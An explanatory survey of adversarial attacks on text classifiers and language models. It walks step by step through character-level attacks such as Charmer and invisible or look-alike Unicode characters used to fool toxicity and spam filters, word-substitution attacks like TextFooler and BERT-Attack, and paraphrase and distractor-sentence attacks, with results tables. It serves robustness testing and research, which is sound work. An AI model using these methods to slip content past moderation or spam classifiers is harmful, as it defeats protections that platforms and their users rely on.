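Trying every edit is slow on a long text. Ranking whole words is faster but ignores where in the word the edit falls, which may matter. Charmer, the attack in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, ranks individual positions in the text.

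A text *S* with |*S*| characters also has |*S*| + 1 gaps: one before each character and one at the end. That makes 2|*S*| + 1 positions. The word "good" has nine, which become visible with a dot in each gap: ·g·o·o·d·

The attacker now makes every edit the same way, by writing a character or a dot at one position and then removing any remaining dots. Writing "f" over the "g" replaces a letter and gives "food". Writing "s" over the last dot inserts a letter and gives "goods". Writing a dot over an "o" deletes a letter and gives "god".

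With an alphabet of 26 letters plus the dot, each of the 9 positions in "good" can take 27 characters, so one edit gives at most 9 × 27 = 243 candidates. Some of these are the same, since deleting either "o" gives "god" and replacing a dot with a dot changes nothing. Without the repeats and the original word, 229 different strings remain.

For whole texts the numbers grow quickly. The movie reviews in the Charmer experiments have 214 positions on average, which gives about 5,800 candidates for one edit and more than 30 million for two. These figures still assume only 26 letters, while real text also has capitals, digits and punctuation. Charmer reduces the work as follows:

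1. It puts a space at each position in turn and records the model's loss. If the position already holds a space, it deletes the space.
2. It keeps the 20 positions where this test gave the highest loss.
3. At each of the 20, it tries every character in the alphabet, as well as deletion.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest loss. If the model now gives the wrong label, the attack has succeeded. If not, it returns to step 1 with the changed text.

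With 26 letters, one round on a review of average length requires 214 tests and then at most 540 candidates to try, or about 750 runs of the model instead of 5,800. The attack stops if it has not succeeded after 10 edits, or after 20 on news items, which are longer.

The loss in these steps is a margin:

loss = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class).

If the correct class scores 0.57 and its closest rival 0.30, the margin is −0.27. An edit that raises the margin to −0.05 brings the two classes almost level, though the label stays the same. Once the margin is above zero, the label is wrong. Charmer works without gradients because computing the margin requires only the model's scores.

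Returning to step 1 after every edit updates the ranking, which DeepWordBug and TextBugger don't do. When the researchers tried keeping between 1 and 70 positions on movie reviews, the success rate rose only slowly beyond 20, while the running time kept growing. A version called Charmer-Fast keeps only the best position.

### How Charmer compared on BERT

The 2024 comparison tests attacks on BERT, a model from 2018, so it belongs to the history of these attacks. It uses short movie reviews from SST-2 and news items from AG News. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE replace whole words. Edits are counted in characters and averaged over successful attacks.

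| Attack | SST-2: success | SST-2: edits | AG News: success | AG News: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100% | 1.47 | 98.51% | 3.68 |
| Charmer-Fast | 100% | 1.74 | 95.86% | 4.85 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.94% | 2.22 | 90.02% | 6.25 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 3.74 | 60.51% | 11.75 |
| TextBugger | 68.49% | 5.97 | 50.85% | 19.79 |
| TextFooler | 95.16% | 17.17 | 78.98% | 53.18 |
| BERT-Attack | 69.57% | 12.19 | 29.90% | 20.66 |
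| BAE | 66.38% | 10.10 | 17.09% | 15.07 |

Charmer comes first in every column, but the table is not a controlled test because the attacks ran under different constraints. Each rival used its own defaults, some of them strict, while Charmer mainly limits the number of edits. Tests by Yoo and colleagues showed that such constraints can affect the success rate more than the search method does. BAE's 17.09% on AG News may therefore be due in large part to the candidates it rejected.

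Counting character edits also favours attacks that change characters, since replacing a single word often takes several edits, even though it leaves no typo.

One part of the paper does compare like with like. The researchers ran Charmer on SST-2 again under rules similar to those of Pruthi and colleagues: no changes to first or last letters or to words of fewer than four characters, no second edit in the same word, and only lowercase letters. Success fell from 100% to 96.65%, and the average number of edits rose from 1.47 to 1.86. Against an undefended BERT, then, the freedom to edit anywhere helped Charmer only a little. (It matters much more when a spelling corrector stands in front of the model.)

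A drawback of that freedom is that a single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. For example, changing "not" to "now" turns "not good" into "now good". Charmer's search doesn't rule this out, so a tester who uses it should read some of the results before counting them all as adversarial examples.

Charmer's texts also fooled other models considerably less often than the model it had searched against. DeepWordBug's texts transferred better. Those made against one LSTM lowered the accuracy of others from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. One plausible reason is that Charmer stops as soon as it finds an edit that works on one particular model, while DeepWordBug damages many of the words that any model would need. The difference matters to an attacker who has to work on a substitute for the target model. With access to the target's scores, Charmer-Fast remained effective on much larger models,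 including Llama 2.

### Changes that a reader cannot see

All of the typos so far are visible to anyone who looks closely. But a computer stores text as a series of numeric codes. The screen turns the codes into shapes, while a language model works from the codes themselves, so two texts can look the same to a person and different to a model. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four ways to bring this about:

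- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. They can add unknown tokens between words or break a word into pieces.
- Look-alike letters come from other alphabets. The Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a" has a code of its own, so a word that contains it may be rare or unknown to the model.
- Reordering marks exist for mixing languages such as English and Arabic. They can make the screen display characters in a different order from the stored one, which is the order the model reads.
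- Deletion marks, such as a stored backspace, remove a character from the display. The model still receives both the character and the mark.

Spammers had used some of these tricks before. The paper added a search for the most damaging places to put them, using a genetic-style method that needs only the model's outputs. Replacing one "a" in "paypal" with a look-alike letter was enough to make Google Translate's English-to-Russian system return the Russian word for "father".

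Look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's open-source toxic-comment classifier by up to 75% with at most five changes. One insult's toxicity score fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Invisible characters had no effect on this classifier, or on two others that recognised names and emotions. Boucher and colleagues think that the tokenizers probably discard these characters, or that the models had seen them in training. A tester therefore needs to try each kind of change separately.

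The researchers also attacked a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, aiming for each of the three answers in turn. With five changes they got the answer they wanted up to 80.0% of the time, and 79.6% when they could see only the model's label, so hiding the scores offered almost no protection. Before any changes the rate was about 33%, because one of the three target answers was already the model's correct one.

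With ten changes, these attacks worked about as well on that model as visible ones such as TextBugger and DeepWordBug. However, a single reordering counts as one change but inserts ten control characters. This makes it a larger change than any typo by edit distance, although the text on the screen looks the same.

Since the reader sees the original text, the correct answer stays the same, which removes the main doubt about attacks that change words. However, the hidden codes may not reach the model. Most programs leave out deleted characters when someone copies text, so deletion attacks usually require sending the codes to the model directly. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) checked which changes survive in text messages. Invisible characters and look-alikes survived delivery to a phone, but the messaging app corrupted the reordering mark while the message was being written. The study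 therefore tested spam filters with only the first two kinds.

Testers don't have to build these attacks themselves, because TextAttack includes a ready-made version of all four.

### Keeping the explanation intact

Some classifiers come with a second program that highlights the words that mattered most to each prediction. This gives a reviewer another way to notice an attack. If a misspelled word changes the classifier's answer, the highlighting may shift to words that have little to do with the question.

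*AdvChar* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this. The attack starts with the word that the explanation highlights most strongly and replaces one of its characters with a similar-looking one. It then compares the order of importance of all the words before and after the change. If the order is still close to the original and the prediction hasn't changed, the attack moves on to the next word.

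The researchers tested seven models, including BERT and GPT-2, with three explanation programs. The attack did best overall with LIME, which explains a prediction by running the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fitting a simple model to the results. With LIME, it succeeded 69.6% of the time on SST-2 and 74.6% on AG News, changing an average of about 1.8 characters.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues measured how closely the explanations before and after the attack matched, using an overlap score from 0 to 1, where 1 means they are the same. On SST-2 with LIME, AdvChar scored above 0.70 for BERT and GPT-2. TextBugger, which does not try to preserve the explanation, scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on the same data set. A reviewer of AdvChar's texts would mostly see the same words highlighted as before, but with a different prediction.

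AdvChar succeeds less often than Charmer did in its own tests, although the two papers used different samples and rules. AdvChar also requires the attacker to see the explanations, which Charmer does not. With LIME, its reported query counts are only about 18 per attack on SST-2 and 34 on AG News, but they presumably leave out the many times LIME runs the classifier to produce each explanation. This matters little if the service provides explanations for free, but an attacker who has to run LIME against a metered service would pay for far more than 18 queries.

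## Replacing words

Attacks that replace whole words with correctly spelled ones get past a spelling checker, the most obvious defence against typos. But the replacement is harder to choose, because it must fit the sentence, keep its meaning and still change the model's prediction.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019), which introduced TextFooler, lists some ways a replacement can fail. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to "show" in the sense of proving something, which is the wrong sense here, and the verb form is also wrong.

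Other replacements fit the sentence but change the correct answer in some tasks. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid with a red hat, but it may no longer follow if "kid" is replaced with "girl".

### Where the candidates come from

Most attacks begin by listing candidate replacements for each word. The oldest source of candidates is a thesaurus. PWWS, a 2019 attack by Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet. It chooses the order in which to change words by combining how much the model relies on each word with how far the best available synonym lowers the correct class's score. An important word with no useful synonym therefore ranks lower.

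WordNet offers few synonyms for most words and none for many names. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) looked for more substitutes in HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. One word may replace another if both are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

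With these candidates and a particle swarm search, the attack succeeded every time against a recurrent network that classified IMDB film reviews. HowNet supplies more candidates, but they need to share only one sense with the original word, so some may match the wrong sense, much like "testify" for "show".

Word embeddings can supply any number of candidate replacements, but they often place antonyms close together. Counter-fitting adjusts the embeddings after training, pulling known synonyms together and pushing known antonyms apart. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses counter-fitted embeddings in a genetic attack. For each word, the attack finds up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5. It then uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, and picks the one that most raises the score of the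 wrong class.

On IMDB reviews, this attack fooled an LSTM 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. A greedy version with the same candidates succeeded only 52% of the time. On pairs of sentences, the attack succeeded only 70% of the time, partly because the sentence it could change had only nine words on average.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler also uses counter-fitted embeddings, but it replaces the genetic search with a single pass through the words. It needs the target model's scores and works as follows:

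1. Delete each word in turn and measure its importance, which is the drop in the correct class's score. If the deletion changes the predicted class, add the rise in the new class's score.
2. Sort the words by importance and remove very common ones such as "the" and "when".
3. Take the most important remaining word and find its 50 nearest neighbours, keeping only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7.
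4. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text and compare the sentence embeddings before and after the change. Discard the candidate if the similarity is below a set threshold.
6. Run the target model on the texts that are left. If any of them changes the prediction, return the one most similar to the original and stop.
7. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's score the most, and return to step 3 with the next word. If no candidate lowers the score, leave the word as it is.

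The sentence embeddings in step 5 come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector. Jin and colleagues do not state the similarity threshold, although it affects the results. Removing the similarity check lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on short movie reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average similarity between the original and changed texts from 0.65 to 0.58.

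### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a model gives the review "A charming film with a superb cast" a positive score of 92%, and the threshold for sentence similarity is 0.8. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The attack runs the model on the full review and on seven versions, each missing one word, which takes eight queries. It starts with "superb" because deleting that word lowers the positive score the most, to 61%. Deleting "charming" lowers it to 70%, and no other deletion lowers it by more than four points.

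| Candidate for "superb" | Cosine similarity | Part of speech | Sentence similarity | Positive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.81 | adjective | 0.96 | 90% |
| splendid | 0.78 | adjective | 0.94 | 83% |
| formidable | 0.72 | adjective | 0.87 | 64% |
| royal | 0.71 | adjective | 0.74 (rejected) | not tested |
| superbly | 0.85 | adverb (rejected) | not tested | not tested |
| terrible | 0.08 (rejected) | not tested | not tested | not tested |

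Only three candidates reach the model, so this round takes three queries. No candidate brings the positive score below 50%. The attack keeps "formidable", which lowered the score the most, and moves on to "charming".

Here the noun "charm" fails the part-of-speech check, and four adjectives pass all the checks. "Delightful" and "lovely" leave the review positive. "Cute" lowers the score to 43% and "quaint" to 36%, so both change the prediction. Of these two, the attack chooses "cute" because its sentence similarity is higher (0.84 compared with 0.81), even though "quaint" lowers the score further.

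The final text is "A cute film with a formidable cast". The attack used 15 queries and changed two of the seven words, or 29%. Most readers would still call the review positive, though "cute" is weaker praise than "charming".

### How well TextFooler worked

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT. On IMDB reviews, it cut an LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1% of the words. BERT was more robust, but its accuracy still fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words changed and an average of 1,134 queries. On AG News, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% with 357 queries, but it had to change 22% of the words, or nine or ten in an average item.

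Most of this effect depended on choosing the right words to replace. BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews was 11.5% when the attack chose the words, but 68.3% when the researchers replaced the same share of words at random. On a set of real and fake news articles, the attack could easily make the model classify real news as fake, but had much more difficulty making it classify fake news as real.

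PWWS, the thesaurus method, remained competitive. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) reports that PWWS reduced an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB to 2.0%. TextFooler reduced it to 0.3%, but PWWS changed only 3.4% of the words. A short list of true synonyms can therefore be enough when a review is long and has many words to change.

TextFooler's replacements can also look odd. In the review "This film is a portrait of grace in this world", it changed "portrait" to "spitting", perhaps because of the phrase "spitting image". The adjusted embedding of a word is the same in every sentence, so the attack can't use it to work out which sense the author meant.

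### Letting a language model suggest the words

A masked language model such as BERT takes the sentence into account, but it can suggest words with the opposite meaning. If the attacker hides "great" in "The film was great", the model may suggest "terrible" as well as "good". The attack then picks the candidate that lowers the positive score the most, so it will probably choose "terrible". The prediction changes to negative, which is correct for the new sentence.

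A part-of-speech check can't stop this, because "great" and "terrible" are both adjectives. Some attacks rely on sentence similarity to reject the antonym, but the two reviews share three of their four words and have the same subject, so their embeddings may still be close. An antonym dictionary or counter-fitted embeddings are better suited because they allow the two words to be compared directly.

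Maheshwary and colleagues combine two remedies. They give BERT the original sentence next to the one with the gap, so the hidden word can still influence the suggestions. They then discard suggestions too far from the original word in the counter-fitted embeddings. In the review where TextFooler used "spitting", their attack changed "portrait" to "sketch".

#### BERT-Attack

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible when BERT suggests replacements, which keeps the suggestions closer to its meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Leaving the word visible also saves time, because one run of BERT produces candidates for every position.

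Keeping the words visible does not completely solve the antonym problem, so for sentiment tasks the attack also uses a dictionary to filter out antonyms. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some antonyms and unrelated words remain.

Rare words take extra work because BERT splits them into pieces and predicts replacements for each piece. If a word has three pieces and each has ten possible replacements, there are 1,000 combinations, and many of them aren't words. The attack uses a language model to calculate each combination's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely it is, and keeps the combinations with the lowest perplexity. When the attack skipped words with several pieces, BERT's accuracy on the attacked Yelp reviews was 7.1% instead of 5.1%.

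The table gives their results against BERT, whose clean accuracy was 90.9% on IMDB and 94.2% on AG News. They tested the genetic attack on only 50 IMDB reviews because it is slow.

| Attack | IMDB: accuracy | IMDB: words changed | IMDB: queries | AG News: accuracy | AG News: words changed | AG News: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
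| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

BERT-Attack was only slightly more damaging than TextFooler, but it needed far fewer queries. It took 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for the genetic attack.

#### BAE

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the original word when generating candidates, which brings back the risk of antonyms. Its main protection is a minimum sentence similarity of 0.8, again measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Replacements must also have the same part of speech as the original word.

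BAE can insert words as well as replace them. To insert one, it puts a gap to the left or right of an important word and lets BERT fill it. The table shows BERT's accuracy on short movie reviews under each version of the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.3% |
| TextFooler | 30.7% |
| BAE, replace only | 44.1% |
| BAE, insert only | 32.1% |
| BAE, replace or insert at each word | 20.3% |
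| BAE, replace and then insert at each word | 19.2% |

When BAE only replaced words, it did less damage than TextFooler, so its advantage here comes from insertion. Insertion can also preserve a text's meaning. BAE changed the review "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", and the prediction became negative. "Platform" makes little sense in the new sentence, but the review is still full of praise.

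#### CLARE

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARE, an attack that can replace a word, insert a word, or merge two words into one. For example, it can replace "fantastic" with "amazing" or insert "highly" into "I recommend". A merge replaces two words with a single gap for the model to fill, so "cybersecurity chief" might become "administrator". If the model fills the gap with one of the two original words, the merge deletes the other.

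CLARE uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to suggest words for each gap. According to *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), a suggestion needs a probability above 0.005 and a similarity above 0.7. CLARE tests the suggestions that meet both thresholds on the target model and records the best change at each position. It then applies these changes one at a time, starting with the most damaging, until the model's prediction changes.

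TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE choose a position before finding candidate words for it. CLARE chooses the position and the new word together, as PWWS does. This seems to help. On AG News, a version of CLARE limited to replacements succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% for BERT-Attack. The full version succeeded 79.1% of the time and changed 6.1% of the words.

In the same test, TextFooler succeeded 56.1% of the time, although the figures for AG News in its own paper work out to about 87%. Part of the difference may come from punctuation, which the CLARE team kept in the texts because they had found that removing it makes models easier to fool.

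Removing CLARE's probability threshold raised the success rate to 95.7% but almost doubled the average perplexity, from 86 to 163. The original news items had a perplexity of 63.

A fluent edit can still change a text's meaning. One Yelp review says the server was new, but this "did not impact our service at all". CLARE inserted the word "looking" and changed "impact" to "enhance", which turns the reassurance into something close to a complaint. In an encyclopedia entry about a clothing store called Yellow Rat Bastard, CLARE added "Mall" to the name, and the predicted class changed from company to building, which is a defensible answer for the edited text. CLARE has no separate filter for antonyms, so it relies on its similarity threshold to catch all such changes.

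#### Using a model against itself

An attacker who uses BERT's suggestions against a classifier built on BERT may be at a disadvantage. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BERT's own suggestions do little to change its internal representation of a sentence. The CLARE results weakly support this. With suggestions from BERT instead of RoBERTa, the success rate against a BERT classifier hardly changed, but the attack had to alter 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. A tester can reduce this risk by taking suggestions from a different model.

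### Changing a single word

Many of these attacks need to change only one word. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that one word was enough in 49% of TextFooler's successful attacks on a BERT classifier of movie reviews, and in about 66% of those by BAE and CLARE. The same words kept reappearing. For example, inserting "online" in business news repeatedly made a news classifier label it as technology news.

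The researchers define a measure for this. The flip capability of a word, κ, is the share of correctly classified sentences whose prediction changes when that word replaces some other word in the sentence. The model's robustness to single-word changes, ρ, is then

ρ = 1 − (average κ over the whole vocabulary).

If a vocabulary had four words with flip capabilities of 40%, 10%, 6% and 4%, the average would be 15% and ρ would be 85%.

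Measuring κ exactly means trying every word at every position in every sentence. For the BERT classifier of AG News, this took 197 hours on one graphics processor. It showed that 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the news items. The most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30, could flip up to 38.7%. For movie reviews, the figures were 12.4% and 49.4%.

These numbers overstate the danger, because κ also counts swaps that change the correct answer, such as replacing "great" with "terrible". Even replacing "great" with a neutral word can flip the classification of "a great film", because it removes the only sign of praise.

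The attack itself, SP-Attack, is stricter. It first estimates κ with gradients, much as HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap, and then tests the most promising changes on the model. It keeps the 50 words with the highest estimates and tries each one at every position in the text, which makes 2,150 candidates for a 43-word news item. Among the candidates that change the model's prediction, it picks one that scores well on similarity and fluency. The attack counts as a success only if the sentence similarity is above 0.8.

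| Attack on BERT | AG News: success | Movie reviews: success |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 72.4% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 41.3% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 90.0% |
| SP-Attack (one word) | 82.7% | 93.5% |

SP-Attack matches CLARE by replacing a single word, but unlike the other three attacks, it requires gradients to find its 50 words. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it. Anyone who had the list could attack the model with access only to its outputs. The finding is therefore most useful to a company testing its own classifier, which can compute the list and check whether a few words can change many of its predictions.

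### Whether readers kept the original label

In most of these papers, people classified some of the changed texts. In the study by Alzantot and colleagues, 20 volunteers read 100 changed reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. For BERT-Attack, three judges classified changed IMDB reviews with 85% accuracy, compared with 91% for unchanged ones. On pairs of sentences, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, so a substantial share of the attacks counted as successful on these pairs may have changed the correct answer.

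Several papers also tested TextFooler, which makes it possible to compare their ratings. The table shows how often readers gave the original label.

| Study | Texts | Unchanged | TextFooler | The study's new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Short movie reviews | not given | 92% | (TextFooler) |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | Three sets of reviews | 90–96% | 79–83% | 84–85% (BAE, replace only) |
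| Li, Zhang and colleagues | AG News | 71% | 70% | 68% (CLARE) |
| Xu and colleagues | AG News | not given | 80% | 87% (SP-Attack) |
| Xu and colleagues | Short movie reviews | not given | 69% | 93% (SP-Attack) |

TextFooler's rating on short movie reviews ranges from 92% in its own paper to 69% in a paper that presents a rival method. This gap need not be bias, since the studies used different judges and target models, but it makes any single rating hard to trust. Ratings also need caution because readers agreed with the official labels on only 71% of unchanged AG News items, perhaps because business and technology news overlap.

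Garg and Ramakrishnan found another reason to have people judge the altered text. When BAE inserted words as well as replacing them, the average sentence similarity went up, but readers recognized the original sentiment less often. Inserting words left more of the original text in place, which seems to have raised the similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

### Arabic and other languages

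Most of this work uses English, where checking that a replacement has the right part of speech catches many grammatical errors. In Arabic, a single word can express gender, number and tense, so a replacement with the right part of speech may still not agree with the words around it. A 2019 attack on Arabic text broke the agreement between nouns and adjectives and fooled both a convolutional and a recurrent network.

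Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested five models that classify the sentiment of tweets. They ranked the words with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. One attack then replaced important words with suggestions from AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT. In a sentence about a friend who consoles you in hard times, it changed "friend" to "companion". The other attack replaced only connecting words, for example swapping one Arabic word for "who" with another.

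| Model | No attack | AraBERT's suggestions | Connecting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 81% | 36% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 60% | 97.5% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 71% | 73.5% |
| mBERT | 87% | 48% | 83% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 50% | 55% |

The models have very different weaknesses. New connecting words barely affected MARBERT, whose training data include Arabic dialects, while AraBERT lost 58 percentage points. English attacks such as TextFooler skip many connecting words, which carry little sentiment, but a tester who did the same here would have missed AraBERT's worst weakness in this comparison.

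AraBERT's suggestions also harmed AraBERT less than they harmed the other models, which fits the idea that a model is poorly suited to attacking itself. In an earlier study that Alajmi and colleagues describe, however, AraBERT's suggestions lowered its own accuracy by about 27% and that of two older networks by only about 5%.

Some of the drops in the table come from large changes. With AraBERT's suggestions, the edit distance for MARBERT and XLM-T exceeded 80%, so the attack rewrote most of the text. Alajmi and colleagues relied on automatic similarity scores and did not ask Arabic readers to classify the altered texts, so it is unclear how many kept their original sentiment.

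Work on other languages is more scattered. Laatyaoui and Saber (2026), in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, point to attacks in Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Basque. Chinese has a practical advantage for word replacement because the HowNet database covers both Chinese and English. For a language without such a database, a masked language model may be the easiest source of candidates, but the attacker still needs a way to recognize antonyms.

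## Paraphrasing and adding sentences

Sentence-level attacks either rewrite the text without changing its meaning or add material that should not affect the answer. The two approaches exploit opposite weaknesses, which Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, call oversensitivity and overstability. An oversensitive model changes its answer when only the wording has changed. An overstable model misses a difference in meaning, so it may treat a sentence about one football player as if it were about another.

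### Rewriting a sentence to fit a new structure

The reviews "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" and "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" are both negative, and they differ only in word order and the change from "a" to "the". But their word-level edit distance is 9, the same as if the attacker had replaced every word, so someone has to judge the meaning instead.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, produced this rewrite with a network that takes a sentence and the grammatical structure its paraphrase should have. They trained it on more than 50 million sentence pairs made by back-translation. Each pair began with an English sentence and its Czech counterpart in a collection of translated texts. A translation program turned the Czech back into English, usually with slightly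 different wording.

A parser then labelled the structure of both sentences as a tree. The full tree has many branches, so the attacker supplies only its top two levels, called a template. For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. One network fills in the rest of the tree, and another writes a paraphrase that fits the full tree.

The researchers picked ten templates at random from the 20 most common and generated a paraphrase with each. They counted the attack as successful if at least one paraphrase made a correct prediction wrong. The paraphrase network gets no feedback from the target model, so the attack works only if one of the ten templates happens to cause an error.

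The researchers attacked LSTMs that classified movie reviews and pairs of sentences. For comparison, they tried ten back-translations of each sentence without controlling the structure. Crowd workers then labelled 100 of the successful texts from each method. A text counted as valid if they gave it the original label.

| Method | Reviews: prediction changed | Reviews: valid | Sentence pairs: prediction changed | Sentence pairs: valid |
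|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase network | 41.8% | 77.1% | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.4% | 81.0% |

If these samples are typical, the paraphrase network produced valid adversarial examples for about 32% of the reviews, and back-translation for about 14%. Many of the invalid texts probably come from templates that do not suit the sentence. For example, a question template changed "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" to "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

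### From single failures to general rules

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) turns paraphrases that cause a model to make a mistake on one sentence into search-and-replace rules. Developers can apply these rules to a whole data set to see how common such mistakes are.

They generate paraphrases by translating sentences into Portuguese and French and back. The translation models give each paraphrase *x*′ of a sentence *x* a probability, but a sentence with many good paraphrases has to share the total among them. To make sentences comparable, the researchers divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

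*S*(*x*, *x*′) = min(1, *P*(*x*′ | *x*) ÷ *P*(*x* | *x*)).

If the original comes back unchanged with a probability of 2% and a paraphrase has a probability of 1%, the paraphrase scores 0.5. The researchers used crowd workers' judgements to set the threshold at 0.0008, so a paraphrase can pass even if it is more than a thousand times less likely than the original sentence.

One of their targets answered questions about pictures. Suppose its answer changes when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?". The method then proceeds as follows:

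1. It proposes several rules that would produce this change, such as replacing "What" with "Which", "What color" with "Which color", or "What" with "Which" only before a noun.
2. It discards rules that preserve the meaning in fewer than 90% of sentences, according to the score. The first rule fails because it would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?".
3. From the remaining rules, it greedily picks a small set that causes mistakes on as many different inputs as possible. This problem has diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee for greedy search applies.
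4. A person rejects any rule that still changes the meaning.

The table shows how often some of these rules turned a correct answer wrong.

| Task | Rule | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Add a second question mark | 3% |
| Questions about a picture | "What" → "Which" before a noun | 3.9% |
| Questions about a picture | "color" → "colour" | 2.2% |
| Movie reviews | "is" → "was" | 4% |
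| Movie reviews | "movie" → "film" | 2% |

Adding a second question mark to "How long is the Rhine?" changed the answer from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000". Some of these failures have simple causes. The picture model's training data had no questions beginning with "Which", and the people who wrote those questions probably used American spelling.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules. These rules flipped 3.0% of the correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of the correct predictions about reviews. The automatic rules that the same people accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, and checking them took less time than writing new ones.

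However, step 4 was necessary because the automatic score had let through many rules that changed the meaning, such as one that replaced "on" with "in". The experts accepted about 17 of 20 automatic rules for reviews but only about 9 of 20 for picture questions.

People did about as well as the program on single sentences. Crowd workers had ten attempts at each sentence and saw at once whether the prediction changed. They found a valid adversarial example 34% of the time for questions about pictures and 25% for reviews, compared with 36% and 26% for the program. The success rates were highest, at 45% and 33%, when people chose from the program's top five suggestions.

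People changed the reviews much more than the program did, with an average edit distance of 43 characters compared with 9. One person turned "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point". The program would probably not have produced this rewrite, because it stays closer to the original structure.

### Adding text that should not matter

Jia and Liang attacked reading comprehension systems, which answer a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. Their attack, AddSent, adds a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles the question but does not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works like this:

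1. Change some key words in the question, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Use grammar rules to combine them into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowd workers correct the sentence, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer.
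5. Run the target model on each remaining version and keep the one that produces the worst answer.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. Across 16 models, AddSent cut the average F1 score from 75.4% to 36.4%. For the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

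A version that doesn't run the target model adds one of the approved sentences at random. It still cut the average for those four models from 75.7% to about 43%. Another version ignores grammar and searches for a string of ten words made from common words and words in the question. It cut the average to 6.7%, but it can take thousands of queries per question and needs the model's probabilities.

People scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs and 79.5% with AddSent. The drop overstates how much the sentences confused them, because AddSent keeps the worst result out of up to five versions, and people sometimes make mistakes by chance. With one randomly chosen sentence, they scored 89.2%.

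These models date from 2017 or earlier, but one result is still a useful warning for testers. After Jia and Liang retrained a model on paragraphs with such sentences, its score under AddSent rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2%. The model seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers. According to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), a later attack called AddSent-Diverse varied the sentences to prevent models from learning such shortcuts.

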